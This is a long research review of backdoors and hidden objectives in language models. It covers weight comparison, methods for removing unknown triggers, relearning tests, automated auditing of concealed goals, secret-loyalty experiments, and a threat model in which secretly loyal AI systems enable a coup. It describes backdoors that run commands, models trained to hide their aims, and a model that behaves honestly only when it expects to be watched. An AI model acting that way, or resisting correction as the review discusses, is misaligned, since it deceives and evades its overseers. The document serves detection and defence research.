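A pass from the five-measurement detector is more reliable than a flag. About one in 10,000 of the checkpoints it passes would be edited, a tenth of the original proportion. This applies only to edits similar to those in the test.

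### Comparison with the original weights

A defender who has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. If the supplier says the file is an unaltered copy, every difference should be zero. Seven edited neurons appear as 21 changed lists of weights in an otherwise identical file. This check needs no threshold and has practically no risk of a false alarm. Comparing hashes is enough to show that something has changed.

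Without the original model, a detector can only judge whether a neuron is unusual among its neighbours, and ordinary training also produces unusual neurons. When Opus 5 wrongly flagged the clean Nemotron, it had found an attention sink, a normal feature of language models in which a token attracts heavy attention for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The original would have the same attention sink, so subtracting one model from the other would have cancelled it out.

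Pogorelec (2026) quotes Papailiopoulos in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* as saying that reliable detection requires this comparison, and that no scan can prove a model safe. A personal blog post by zxsimon, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, also supports this. zxsimon found that comparing suspect models with their base led to the more successful methods, while a probe like Anthropic's responded about as strongly to fake triggers as to real ones.

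The comparison is less clear-cut if the suspect is a legitimate variant, because fine-tuning and compression change most of the weights. The defender then has to look for a pattern in the differences. Lazarus stands out because it changes a few weight lists a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many of them a little. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning would not stand out this way, because its changes are also spread through the network.

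Sometimes there is no trustworthy original to compare against. If an employee edits a new model before its first release, the official version contains the backdoor, and later copies will match it. The developer might still have an earlier checkpoint from the same training run, but outsiders usually won't. The publisher of a modified model may name the wrong base model or none. If the backdoor came from poisoned pretraining data, a clean version of that model never existed. Customers who use a model over the internet can't examine its weights.

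Removing dormant neurons, as fine-pruning does in image classifiers, might remove the command, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

### Provenance and permissions

Zeng and colleagues advise repositories to compare each model with its declared base, have AI agents audit the weights, and show the results before anyone downloads the file. They also recommend signed provenance records. A developer that signs its checkpoints can detect an edit made between training and deployment, unless whoever made the edit can also sign the file. Behaviour should be tested on the hardware that will run the model, because in CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026), identical weights stayed dormant on one kind of chip but ran a command on another.

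The remaining advice assumes that a backdoored model may go undetected. Companies should keep passwords and production systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, run the code it writes in isolation, and restrict its network access. A person should approve any command with serious consequences. These limits work against every backdoor whose payload is a command, but not against an agent that covertly writes flawed code for someone else to run.

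## Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage a backdoor can do, but the backdoor stays in the model. Someone who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on ordinary prompts with the trigger added, paired with ordinary answers. Someone who has downloaded a suspect model usually doesn't know the trigger, and Anthropic found that ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in place. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

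### Planting a known backdoor and training it away

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Locphylax, a method in which the defender adds new backdoors to a model that may already have one. The defender first fine-tunes the model to respond to a few new triggers with a harmless fixed sentence, such as "What can I say". A second round of fine-tuning, called recovery, teaches the model to answer normally when those triggers appear. The original trigger is not in the data for either round.

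The original backdoor should disappear too because the first round makes it use some of the same parts of the network as the new ones. Lin and colleagues observed that the activations for known and unknown triggers cluster together after the new backdoors are added. They then tested which parts of the network the backdoors depended on, using a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and the original trigger "Current year 2024". Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which compute attention separately. They disabled one head at a time by spreading its attention evenly.

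The original backdoor at first depended most on layer 18, where disabling a head lowered its success rate by about 40%. After the first round it depended on layer 4, as the new backdoors did, and disabling a single head there lowered its success rate by about 94%. This is better evidence than the clustering alone because it shows that the original backdoor had come to depend on the same parts of the model as the new ones, but it comes from only one model and one trigger.

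A small calculation shows why sharing helps and why it may not be enough. Let a and b be how strongly the known and unknown triggers activate a shared pathway, and let w be how strongly that pathway changes the answer:

> score of the known trigger = w·a
>
> score of the unknown trigger = w·b

Suppose that a backdoor works when its score is above 5, and that w = 3 and a = b = 2, so the known trigger's score (wa) and the unknown trigger's score (wb) are both 6. Recovery training uses only the known trigger. If it lowers w to 1, both scores drop to 2 and both backdoors stop working. If it lowers a to 0.5 instead, the known trigger's score drops to 1.5, but the unknown trigger's score stays at 6 and its backdoor still works. Planting several known triggers should favour the first outcome, because each has its own a but training on any of them pushes down the same w.

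The main tests used versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion weights to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The original triggers were the nonsense word "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" and a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. After treatment, the attack success rate averaged 4.41%. According to the paper's abstract, the advantage over other methods is 28.1% to 69.3%. In the main comparison, though, the best rival, Fine-Mixing, averaged about 18.5%, only 14 percentage points higher. Fine-Mixing blends the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model before fine-tuning.

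Accuracy on clean reviews changed by less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the treated models averaged 63.65%, slightly more than before treatment. Neither test involves writing, so the quality of longer answers could have declined unnoticed.

Choosing between "positive" and "negative" is also closer to labelling images than to writing code. Lin and colleagues tested a more open-ended backdoor, which made a model begin with a refusal but then give a harmful answer. Locphylax reduced its success rate to 0% in both models tested, while ordinary fine-tuning left 34.6% in one and 7.7% in the other. But the test had only 26 samples, so the true rate after Locphylax could plausibly be as high as about 11%. For backdoors that attackers planted by editing weights or corrupting human feedback, the success rate after treatment was between 0% and 8.25%.

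### Does the unknown backdoor always go too?

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) object in *BackFlush* that nobody has validated Locphylax's central assumption in practice, but their own method relies on a similar effect. The method trains the suspect model on extra data and then makes it unlearn that data. They report an attack success rate of about 1% and clean accuracy of about 99%.

The first version of the unlearning step also destroyed watermarks. Some developers watermark a model by giving it a secret phrase and a fixed response to it, so that they can later prove the model is theirs. Because a watermark works in the same way as a backdoor, Rachapudi and colleagues developed a gentler version of the step to preserve watermarks. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also plants a backdoor in order to remove it. Because fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests,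 it includes examples of refusals in the training data.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests the idea more broadly, in 115 experiments on a Qwen agent with 8 billion weights. The original triggers were places, network addresses, languages and a formal style of writing. The payloads included deleting files and transferring money. In each experiment the researchers planted a second backdoor on top of the first and checked what had happened to the original:

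| Result of planting the second backdoor | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Original backdoor gone | about 56% |
| Original trigger now sets off the second backdoor's payload | about 19% |
| Original backdoor fully working | about 15% |
| Original backdoor partly working | about 10% |

When the defender's planted trigger was of the same type as the original, such as when both were places, the original backdoor always became less effective. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger can match its type only by luck or by planting many triggers.

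The researchers then trained the second backdoor away, after which the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. This worked in 21 of 22 runs where the model learned simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 where it learned to announce that it had noticed a trigger and then refuse the payload. Backdoors were harder to remove when one model had several. Planting another backdoor erased only about 36% of them, although training that one away brought 19 of 21 below 5%.

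These results support Lin and colleagues on the average case. They also show that a defender can't tell whether the original backdoor is gone by testing the known one. The known backdoor's payload had disappeared completely in 37 of the 40 runs and almost completely in the other three, yet the original backdoor's rate was still above 5% in five runs.

### Silencing a few neurons

If a backdoor depends on a few neurons, a defender could disable them and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Fine-pruning targets neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. DeCNIP, the method Li, Han and colleagues (2026) present in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, instead targets neurons that respond to a trigger. Because the real trigger is unknown, DeCNIP first searches for a substitute.

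The search starts with three exclamation marks in front of harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. It swaps tokens one at a time, keeping changes that make the model's response more like its response to a harmless request. The resulting strings are mostly gibberish and have little in common with the real triggers, but they work about as well. DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation with and without the substitute trigger, and sharply reduces the weights of neurons that react strongly to it, about 0.1% of the total.

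DeCNIP reduced the average success rate of the original triggers from 65.2% to 2.5% across five models with 7 to 9 billion weights and four kinds of attack. The treated models kept about 97% of their performance in conversation and programming. A pruning method designed to make models smaller left the average attack success rate at 29.9%. Fine-tuning on safe answers left it at 22.6%, with results ranging from 1.2% on one Qwen model to 54.1% on Llama 2. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, DeCNIP reduced the rate from 56.5% to 7.3%.

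The method still depends partly on knowing the trigger. It accepts a substitute only if it works at least 90% as often as the original trigger, and a defender without the original could not calculate that threshold. Every payload was also a jailbreak, so some of the gibberish DeCNIP found may be general jailbreaks, like the strings that similar searches produced for Hughes and colleagues. The original triggers still stopped working, so general jailbreaks and these triggers probably use some of the same neurons. That overlap might not exist for a backdoor that inserts a flaw into code.

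Hughes and colleagues' pruning experiments suggest that whether pruning removes a backdoor depends heavily on its payload. They removed attention heads, layers or individual weights from their backdoored models. Removing whole heads or layers disabled backdoors that suppress refusals but preserved much of the models' general ability. Removing individual weights throughout the model also lowered these backdoors' success rate, to about 2%, but the score on MMLU fell to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of the answers survived pruning and sometimes grew stronger as the rest of the model deteriorated. It was evidently spread at least as widely through the network as the model's ordinary abilities.

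### Adversarial training on activations

Adversarial training on prompts failed in Anthropic's experiment because the prompts didn't contain the trigger. In 2024, Stephen Casper and others proposed latent adversarial training, which changes the model's activations instead of its prompts. A trigger can affect the output only by changing the activations, so a defender can try to imitate that change without finding the trigger.

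Let h be the activations on an ordinary prompt and δ a change to them that is no larger than a limit ε. Training looks for the weights that minimise

> max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(good answer, given h + δ)

The inner step finds the change that does the most harm, and the outer step trains the model to answer well despite it. If ε is too small, no allowed change resembles the trigger's effect. If ε is too large, the model has to ignore differences it needs for ordinary work.

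A method called BEEAR applied this to backdoors in the same year. It searches for one change that produces unwanted responses to many prompts, then fine-tunes the model to respond safely despite it. The search requires a definition of an unwanted response, and Rachapudi and colleagues object that BEEAR works only if the defender correctly anticipates the payload. Harmful answers are easier to anticipate than a subtle programming flaw.

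CROW, which followed in 2025, trains the model to keep its activations consistent from one layer to the next, on the assumption that a trigger disrupts this consistency. It needs no description of the payload. In Li and colleagues' tests, CROW reduced the average attack success rate from 65.2% to 44.6%. They ran it with its default settings, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, likewise conclude that how well such methods remove backdoors depends on the model and the attack.

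### Editing out a direction

Kim and colleagues designed their method, NEEDLE, for the easier case in which a scanner such as Microsoft's has already recovered the trigger, but it also shows what can go wrong when the trigger is unknown. They subtract a model's average activations on ordinary prompts from those on triggered prompts to get a direction b that largely captures the backdoor. They then edit the weights so that no layer can write anything along b. Steering makes a similar change to the activations, but it has to be applied every time the model runs, whereas the weight edit is permanent.

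The difficulty is that b overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. Take a layer with only two output numbers, v = (3, 2), and let b = (1, 0) have length 1. The simple way to remove the backdoor is

> v′ = v − (b·v)·b = (0, 2)

If the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), the refusal signal r·v falls from 3.4 to 1.6, so the model may start to comply with requests that it should refuse. NEEDLE subtracts along a direction u that has no overlap with r:

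> u = b − (r·b)·r = (0.64, −0.48)
>
> v′ = v − (b·v)·u / |u|² = (0, 4.25)

The backdoor signal is zero again, but the refusal signal is still 3.4. The actual method protects four refusal directions because most of the overlap lies outside the main one. Kim and colleagues report that the method had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared, including 0% for backdoors that insert code.

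Other methods try to find the direction without a trigger. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to a language model, with the trusted base model. On Llama 3.1, five backdoored adapters shifted the refusal directions much more than an adapter trained on clean data. One clean adapter is too few to show how much legitimate adapters vary. For models that process both images and text, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports attack success rates of 0% in every setting. Ordinary fine-tuning left rates above 83% for five of six attacks on one of the models. On another model, it reduced one attack's success rate to 0.2%, but the model's score on its normal task fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

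Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), a Russian news report from November, describes three more methods:

- Li and Kim remove suspicious directions from both the input and the output side of an adapter, without retraining. Attack success fell from almost 100% to less than 10%.
- A second method is for developers who have to train on data they don't trust. It adds several modules to the network and steers the backdoor into one of them during training, so that they can switch that module off before release. In most tests on four families of models, attack success fell to between 0% and 10%.
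- The third makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different backdoor in each and looks for components that change in all of them. The defender suppresses those components and then fine-tunes the model briefly. Kim and colleagues describe a method of this kind, called BD-VAX.

The second method works because the developer decides in advance where the backdoor will go. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) also benefits from control over the design, because it uses adapters in which only a few components are active at a time. Disabling the components that carried the backdoor removed it on at least 99.9% of new prompts. An attacker has no reason to publish a backdoor in a form that is this easy to remove.

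### Suppression and erasure

A treatment can stop the payload by erasing what the model learned about the backdoor, or by suppressing the backdoor, which only blocks the path from trigger to payload. A suppressed backdoor may return if later training reopens that path, as happened in the Llama models that had learned to talk like pirates. Some treated agents no longer carried out the payload but still had traces of the original trigger in their middle layers.

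Researchers use a relearning test to tell whether a treatment removed a backdoor or only suppressed it. They train the treated model on a few examples of the original backdoor and measure how quickly it returns. If the model relearns the backdoor faster than a model that never had it, the treatment left some trace of it behind.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, ran this test on adapters for Qwen models, mostly one with half a billion weights. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script. They first removed the backdoor without its trigger. They added polite phrases such as "thank you" to ordinary prompts, found the direction in which the adapter's output changed most, and removed that direction, which took about a second. These adapters have only eight internal channels, and in most of them one direction dominates the response to almost any addition, including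 the trigger. Before the edit, 70.3% of 1,000 prompts with various triggers set off the payload, and afterwards none did. The method failed on an adapter for another model, Spark, where attack success fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%.

They then merged each treated adapter into its base model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. An epoch is one pass through those examples.

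| Starting point | Before | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Gao's edit, one direction removed | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *LoRA-Patch* | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Li and Kim's method, two versions | 0% | 92–97% | 100% | 100% |
| Six directions removed on both sides | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapter disabled | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
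| New adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 42% | 100% |

Most treated models relearned the backdoor in one epoch, while the clean base model, which serves as the baseline, needed two. During the first epoch, the average loss on the poisoned examples was 0.40 for the model with one direction removed and 2.27 for the clean model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 67% and 10% for each correct token, so the treated model could still largely predict a payload that it no longer produced. NEEDLE did worse still. The backdoor succeeded 58% of the time before any relearning, because the adapter has so few channels that the backdoor and the adapter's normal function overlap heavily. Kim and colleagues had designed NEEDLE for whole models, which have more channels in which to separate the two.

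Fu and Gao also checked that the remaining structure was responsible for the fast relearning. When they scrambled the directions in the poisoned adapter but kept the overall size of its changes, the model relearned the backdoor as slowly as a clean one learned it. Removing more directions also slowed relearning. As the remaining signal fell from 58% to 12% of its original strength, the backdoor's success rate after one epoch dropped from 100% to zero.

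An attacker who could retrain a user's model wouldn't need what remains of the old backdoor, since five examples and two epochs are enough to plant it in a clean model. The test is therefore useful mainly as a measurement. The danger for a user is that harmless later training might revive a suppressed backdoor, as it did in the pirate models. Fu and Gao did not test this.

Slow relearning does not prove that a backdoor was erased either. The adapter trained on clean examples resisted the backdoor better than the base model, which had no backdoor to erase. Fu and Gao built similar resistance into one of their methods by adding directions from a clean adapter. With that method, the attack success rate after two epochs was 25% on a set of 12 prompts and about 43% on a set of 50. A treatment could therefore score well by making any new backdoor harder to learn while leaving part of the old one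 in place.

### Certifying a model whose trigger is unknown

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the original trigger and used it to measure the result. A user who doesn't know the trigger cannot do this, and cannot run the relearning test either, because it requires examples of the backdoor.

Fu and Gao found no successful attacks in 1,000 prompts, and they calculate with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at most 0.38%. That limit applies only to the triggers they tried in the model they treated, so it does not cover a second backdoor in the same model or a backdoor in another model.

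The user has to rely on how often a treatment worked for others. In the agent experiments, the treatment failed to bring the original backdoor below 5% in five of 40 runs. If the user's model resembles those agents, the chance that the backdoor still works is about one in eight, and tests on ordinary prompts would not show whether it does. The risk could be higher, because most of the test backdoors were not designed to survive removal, and attackers can try published treatments on their own models before releasing them.

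### Repair or replacement

Instead of repairing a backdoored adapter, the user can delete it, which leaves the base model and removes any backdoor that was only in the adapter. The user loses the adapter's function, but Fu and Gao trained a new one on 1,000 clean examples in about nine minutes. Repair may not preserve much of that function anyway. On ordinary examples of the adapter's task, perplexity was 23.3 after the basic repair and 24.6 with the adapter disabled, so by this measure the repaired adapter was barely better than none. Adding directions from a clean adapter lowered perplexity to 6.5, but anyone who has a clean adapter for the same task could use that instead.

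Replacement is harder when the backdoor is in a complete model. If someone added it by fine-tuning or editing the weights, the user can go back to the original release and repeat any legitimate fine-tuning. If it came from poisoned pretraining data, the developer would have to pay to pretrain the model again, and the new model would learn the same backdoor unless someone had found and removed the poisoned documents.

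Repair is most attractive in this last case, but there is little evidence that it works there. Repair methods have been tested mainly on backdoors that researchers added to finished models, usually models with fewer than ten billion weights. A developer can still use a repair method to lower the risk, as long as the model's permissions stay as limited as they would be without the repair.

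## A model with a hidden goal instead of a fixed trigger

Most methods for removing a backdoor assume that somebody chose a trigger and a payload in advance and trained the model to connect them. A model could instead have a hidden goal, such as helping a particular company, and work out from the context when and how to act on it. There would then be no single input that always sets off the behaviour and no single output to look for.

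An idealised rule shows the difference. Suppose that a model with a hidden goal acts only when

> gain from acting > (chance of being caught) × (loss if caught)

If exposure would set the goal back 1,000 times as much as one covert act would advance it, the model acts covertly only when the chance of being caught is below 0.1%. It might answer a request honestly during a test and slant its answer to the same request in ordinary use. Nobody has to specify either behavior during training, because both follow from the goal.

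*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies hidden behaviours by how wide a range of situations activates them and how freely the model chooses what to do. Both scales run from narrow, such as a secret phrase that produces a fixed sentence, to broad, such as a model that looks for opportunities in every conversation and picks its own methods. It is not yet known whether anyone can build a model of the broad kind with current methods.

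### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden aim. The aim was reward hacking, or getting high scores in training without doing the task well. The reward model, which scores answers in reinforcement learning, may have biases that a trained model can exploit, such as extra credit for length. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the exercise included 52 such biases. Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal its aim from anyone who asked.

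Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden goal. *Diff Mining* reports that tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team to succeed.

One technique that can recover such an aim is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations h as a sum of features:

> h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and almost all of the f's are zero for any one token. Many directions correspond to a recognisable subject, so an auditor can see which subjects are active while the model answers a harmless question. Other techniques in the game needed only the model's text. The auditor could have the model write the user's side of a conversation, much as Microsoft's scanner does, or continue a document with no chat format.

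Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that direct questions had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes the results as mixed.

Three successes out of four show that an audit can find a concealed aim, but are weak evidence of how often audits would succeed on other models. Auditors did worse in a second game in 2025, when Jordan Taylor and others gave them five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

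### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

People cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so researchers have replaced the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test for these agents from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It covers 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and uncritical praise that only Anthropic researchers receive.

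They planted each behaviour by training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaves this way. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each target, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of target and tool.

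| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

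How a model had learned its behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Average success was 51.3% for document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for conversation-trained models with the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Document-trained models can probably repeat the descriptions of their behaviour they were trained on, while models trained only on examples of the behaviour have no such text to repeat. An attacker would therefore have good reason to avoid training on documents.

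Some tools helped greatly in particular cases. The auditor rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers through chat. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed up this clue and succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

However, the auditor didn't always succeed when it had useful evidence. In a model that cheated on coding tests, features from a sparse autoencoder pointed to programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor then wasted effort on these false leads. The clean model in Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment had also made false admissions when offered rewards for confessing.

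Allowing the auditor ten guesses raised these rates. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the test does not measure how often the auditor would report one in a clean model. However, a more capable auditor might do better with the same tools.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 83% to 91% of the time with a new form of honesty steering, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. All of the models were document-trained, the kind that is easier to audit.

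*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 of AuditBench's smaller Qwen models behaved as described. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to provoke it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed, and the paper's method worked on all seven. Some audits of the Qwen models may therefore have failed more because the behaviour was weak than because it was well hidden.

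Another experiment tried to switch hidden objectives off. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models that promoted an invented dessert, defended Ptolemy's astronomy or advocated the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The method describes a model's activations h with features z that it shares with a panel of other models, and keeps what is left over:

> r = h − D·z

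Here D maps the shared features back into activations, so r contains what is specific to this model. Suppressing the features found in r reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of the test prompts to none. The researchers found those features in transcripts where the objective was already visible, so an auditor would first have to provoke the behaviour to find them the same way.

### Training a secret loyalty and searching for it

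A model has a secret loyalty if someone intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who use or check it. The actor, called the principal, could be a state, a company or a person. An undisclosed preference can also arise by accident. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model had information about who made it.

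Lamerton and Roger planted loyalties in three Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. If a user had extreme views and acting on them would benefit a certain politician, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The training set contained about 60,000 invented conversations. In some of them, the user was not extreme or the beneficiary was another politician, and the model refused.

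Each model showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations where it was meant to. It did so in at most 2.5% of conversations without the right kind of user and at most 1% of those about the wrong politician. A version trained without the refusals favoured the wrong politician in 19% of conversations, although the true figure may be nearer 13% because the automated judge flagged too much.

Lamerton and Roger then tested five ways of extracting the secret through text alone, including direct questions and dictating the first words of the answer. They gave the auditor different amounts of information:

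| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method on the three models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the situation | 17% |

The 17% detection rate is more encouraging than it looks. It means five revealing answers out of 30, and an auditor who suspects the right politician needs only one, because the original Qwen models never produced a false alarm in this test. The main difficulty is guessing the name. When the researchers mixed the poisoned conversations into a larger amount of ordinary data, detection was rarer, and no method produced more than one revealing answer in 30.

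Petri, which holds whole conversations with a model, did no better without the politician's name. When given both the name and the situation, it provoked the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of conversations before loyalty training, so this test could not distinguish a loyal model from a badly behaved one.

Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations were from each of three mixtures. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the top three was. These results suggest a false-positive rate of about 2% and a detection rate of perhaps 40%, though both estimates rest on very few conversations. At that detection rate, a filter would leave more than half of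 the poisoned conversations in the data.

These models are closer to backdoored models than to agents with a goal. They respond to one kind of situation in one way, and the experiment gives no evidence that they plan on the politician's behalf. The loyalty was also unreliable. In Petri's conversations, the models trained on diluted data showed it at most 3% of the time, which makes them harder to catch but less useful to the politician. Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that read the weights or activations.

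### What changes when there is no fixed trigger

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a secret loyalty in the full sense would change the defender's task in several ways. Few of these arguments have been tested in experiments.

Neural Cleanse and similar methods look for a small change to the input that always has the same effect. A model that weighs opportunity against risk might respond differently to two similar prompts, so there may be no such change to find. This argument is based on how the methods work and hasn't been tested, because nobody has built a model with a broad loyalty to test it on.

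A defender can narrow the search for a hidden loyalty by considering who would benefit from it. A trigger could be any of 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases, but few actors have both the means and the motive to subvert a major model. *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 more if every technical insider counts. Lamerton and Roger's results partly support testing for likely beneficiaries, since only auditors who knew the politician succeeded with the text-based methods.

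Testing one candidate takes much more work than testing one phrase. With 25 candidates, 40 possible situations and 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor needs

> 25 × 40 × 20 = 20,000 conversations

For 2,000 candidates, the total is 1.6 million. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for a moderately broad list. A large developer could probably manage the smaller total, but the right situation might not be among the 40.

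The model's deliberation might also reveal its hidden goal. The model has to consider the principal, the opportunity and the risk before deciding that now is a bad time to act, and this could leave traces in its written reasoning or activations even if its answer is innocent. The idea is untested for secret loyalties, and the post calls such methods somewhat aspirational. Anthropic's probe results support it only weakly because the probes detected a planted backdoor whose trigger was present. A loyalty that stays inactive until a password appears might leave no traces before then.

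Researchers have directly measured only one difference, the amount of training data needed. Lamerton and Roger gave the 7-billion-weight Qwen model an ordinary backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply. The backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach 70%. If this holds more widely, planting a loyalty would take far more than the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish. However, the comparison covers only one model and one loyalty, and many of the 60,000 examples taught the model when not to act.

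A commenter on the post disputes that loyalty is hard to teach, arguing that language models have already learned what the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a covert supporter would behave, so training only has to connect this knowledge to a cue. The commenter cites an experiment in which Owain Evans's team trained a model on harmless biographical details, such as the name of a dog. The model connected the details to Adolf Hitler and answered in his persona when the cue was present. The post's author agrees that models have the knowledge, but replies that a lasting disposition to pursue somebody's interests in new situations is harder to instil than a persona.

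The poisoned data may also look innocent. In the Phantom Transfer experiment, Draganov and others prompted a model to love the United Kingdom, collected its answers to unrelated questions and removed every explicit reference to the country. Other models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favour the UK. The effect persisted even when the answers were paraphrased or passed through a filter designed with full knowledge of the attack. Naming the UK as a favourite country is far simpler than scheming on its behalf, and nobody has shown that the technique can produce such scheming.

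### How a secret loyalty could lead to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why secret loyalties could have effects far beyond a single model. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order. AI systems that replace these people would remove that check if they all obeyed one person. The argument concerns AI that governments and armies use widely and that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy.

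In the secret version of the plan, the head of an AI company replaces human researchers with AI systems that openly follow orders, and tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation passes the loyalty on to the one it builds. Outside auditors find nothing because their AI is weaker than the company's. Eventually the company's systems design or control military equipment, and the head orders them to seize power. The systems don't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

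Each handover is also an opportunity to catch the plot, because a model cannot influence its successor without touching the training data, the code or the weights. If every generation carried an independent 10% risk of exposure, the risk over five generations would be

> 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Monitoring these few points is easier than checking every answer a model gives, provided the monitors are trustworthy. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Bowers and others needed only 32 poisoned examples to put a backdoor in a safety filter.

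### Doubts about instilling a loyalty reliably

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. Davidson gives several reasons in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Models have haphazard personalities, so a secret loyalty might become visible at the wrong moment. Training leaves records, and an employee may run a test the plotters did not expect. If somebody keeps the weights, a better test five years later could expose even a loyalty that passes every current test.

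In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Davidson still thought that text-based audits could probably catch a secret loyalty. Four months later, such audits missed the loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's models. Those loyalties were too narrow to help anyone take over a country, though, and a broader one would show in the model's behavior in more situations.

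A loyalty may also generalise in ways that its designer did not intend. Models that researchers trained to write insecure code also endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans. Training a model to favour one dictator might similarly make it praise dictators in general. *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* finds little evidence that this will be a lasting obstacle, since the loyalties planted so far have mostly stayed limited to their intended targets. But Lamerton and Roger's model trained without refusal examples also started to favour similar politicians, so keeping its loyalty narrow required additional training.

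Later training is another problem for the plotters. Developers keep updating their models, and a loyalty planted in the ninth month of a year-long run has to survive the remaining three months. The post argues that the model would have to resist correction, perhaps by pretending to have changed. Such resistance is much harder to instil than a preference. The plotters could avoid the problem by secretly replacing the finished model with a loyal copy. No audit of the official model would detect the swap, and Davidson suspects that AI companies do not yet reliably prevent it.

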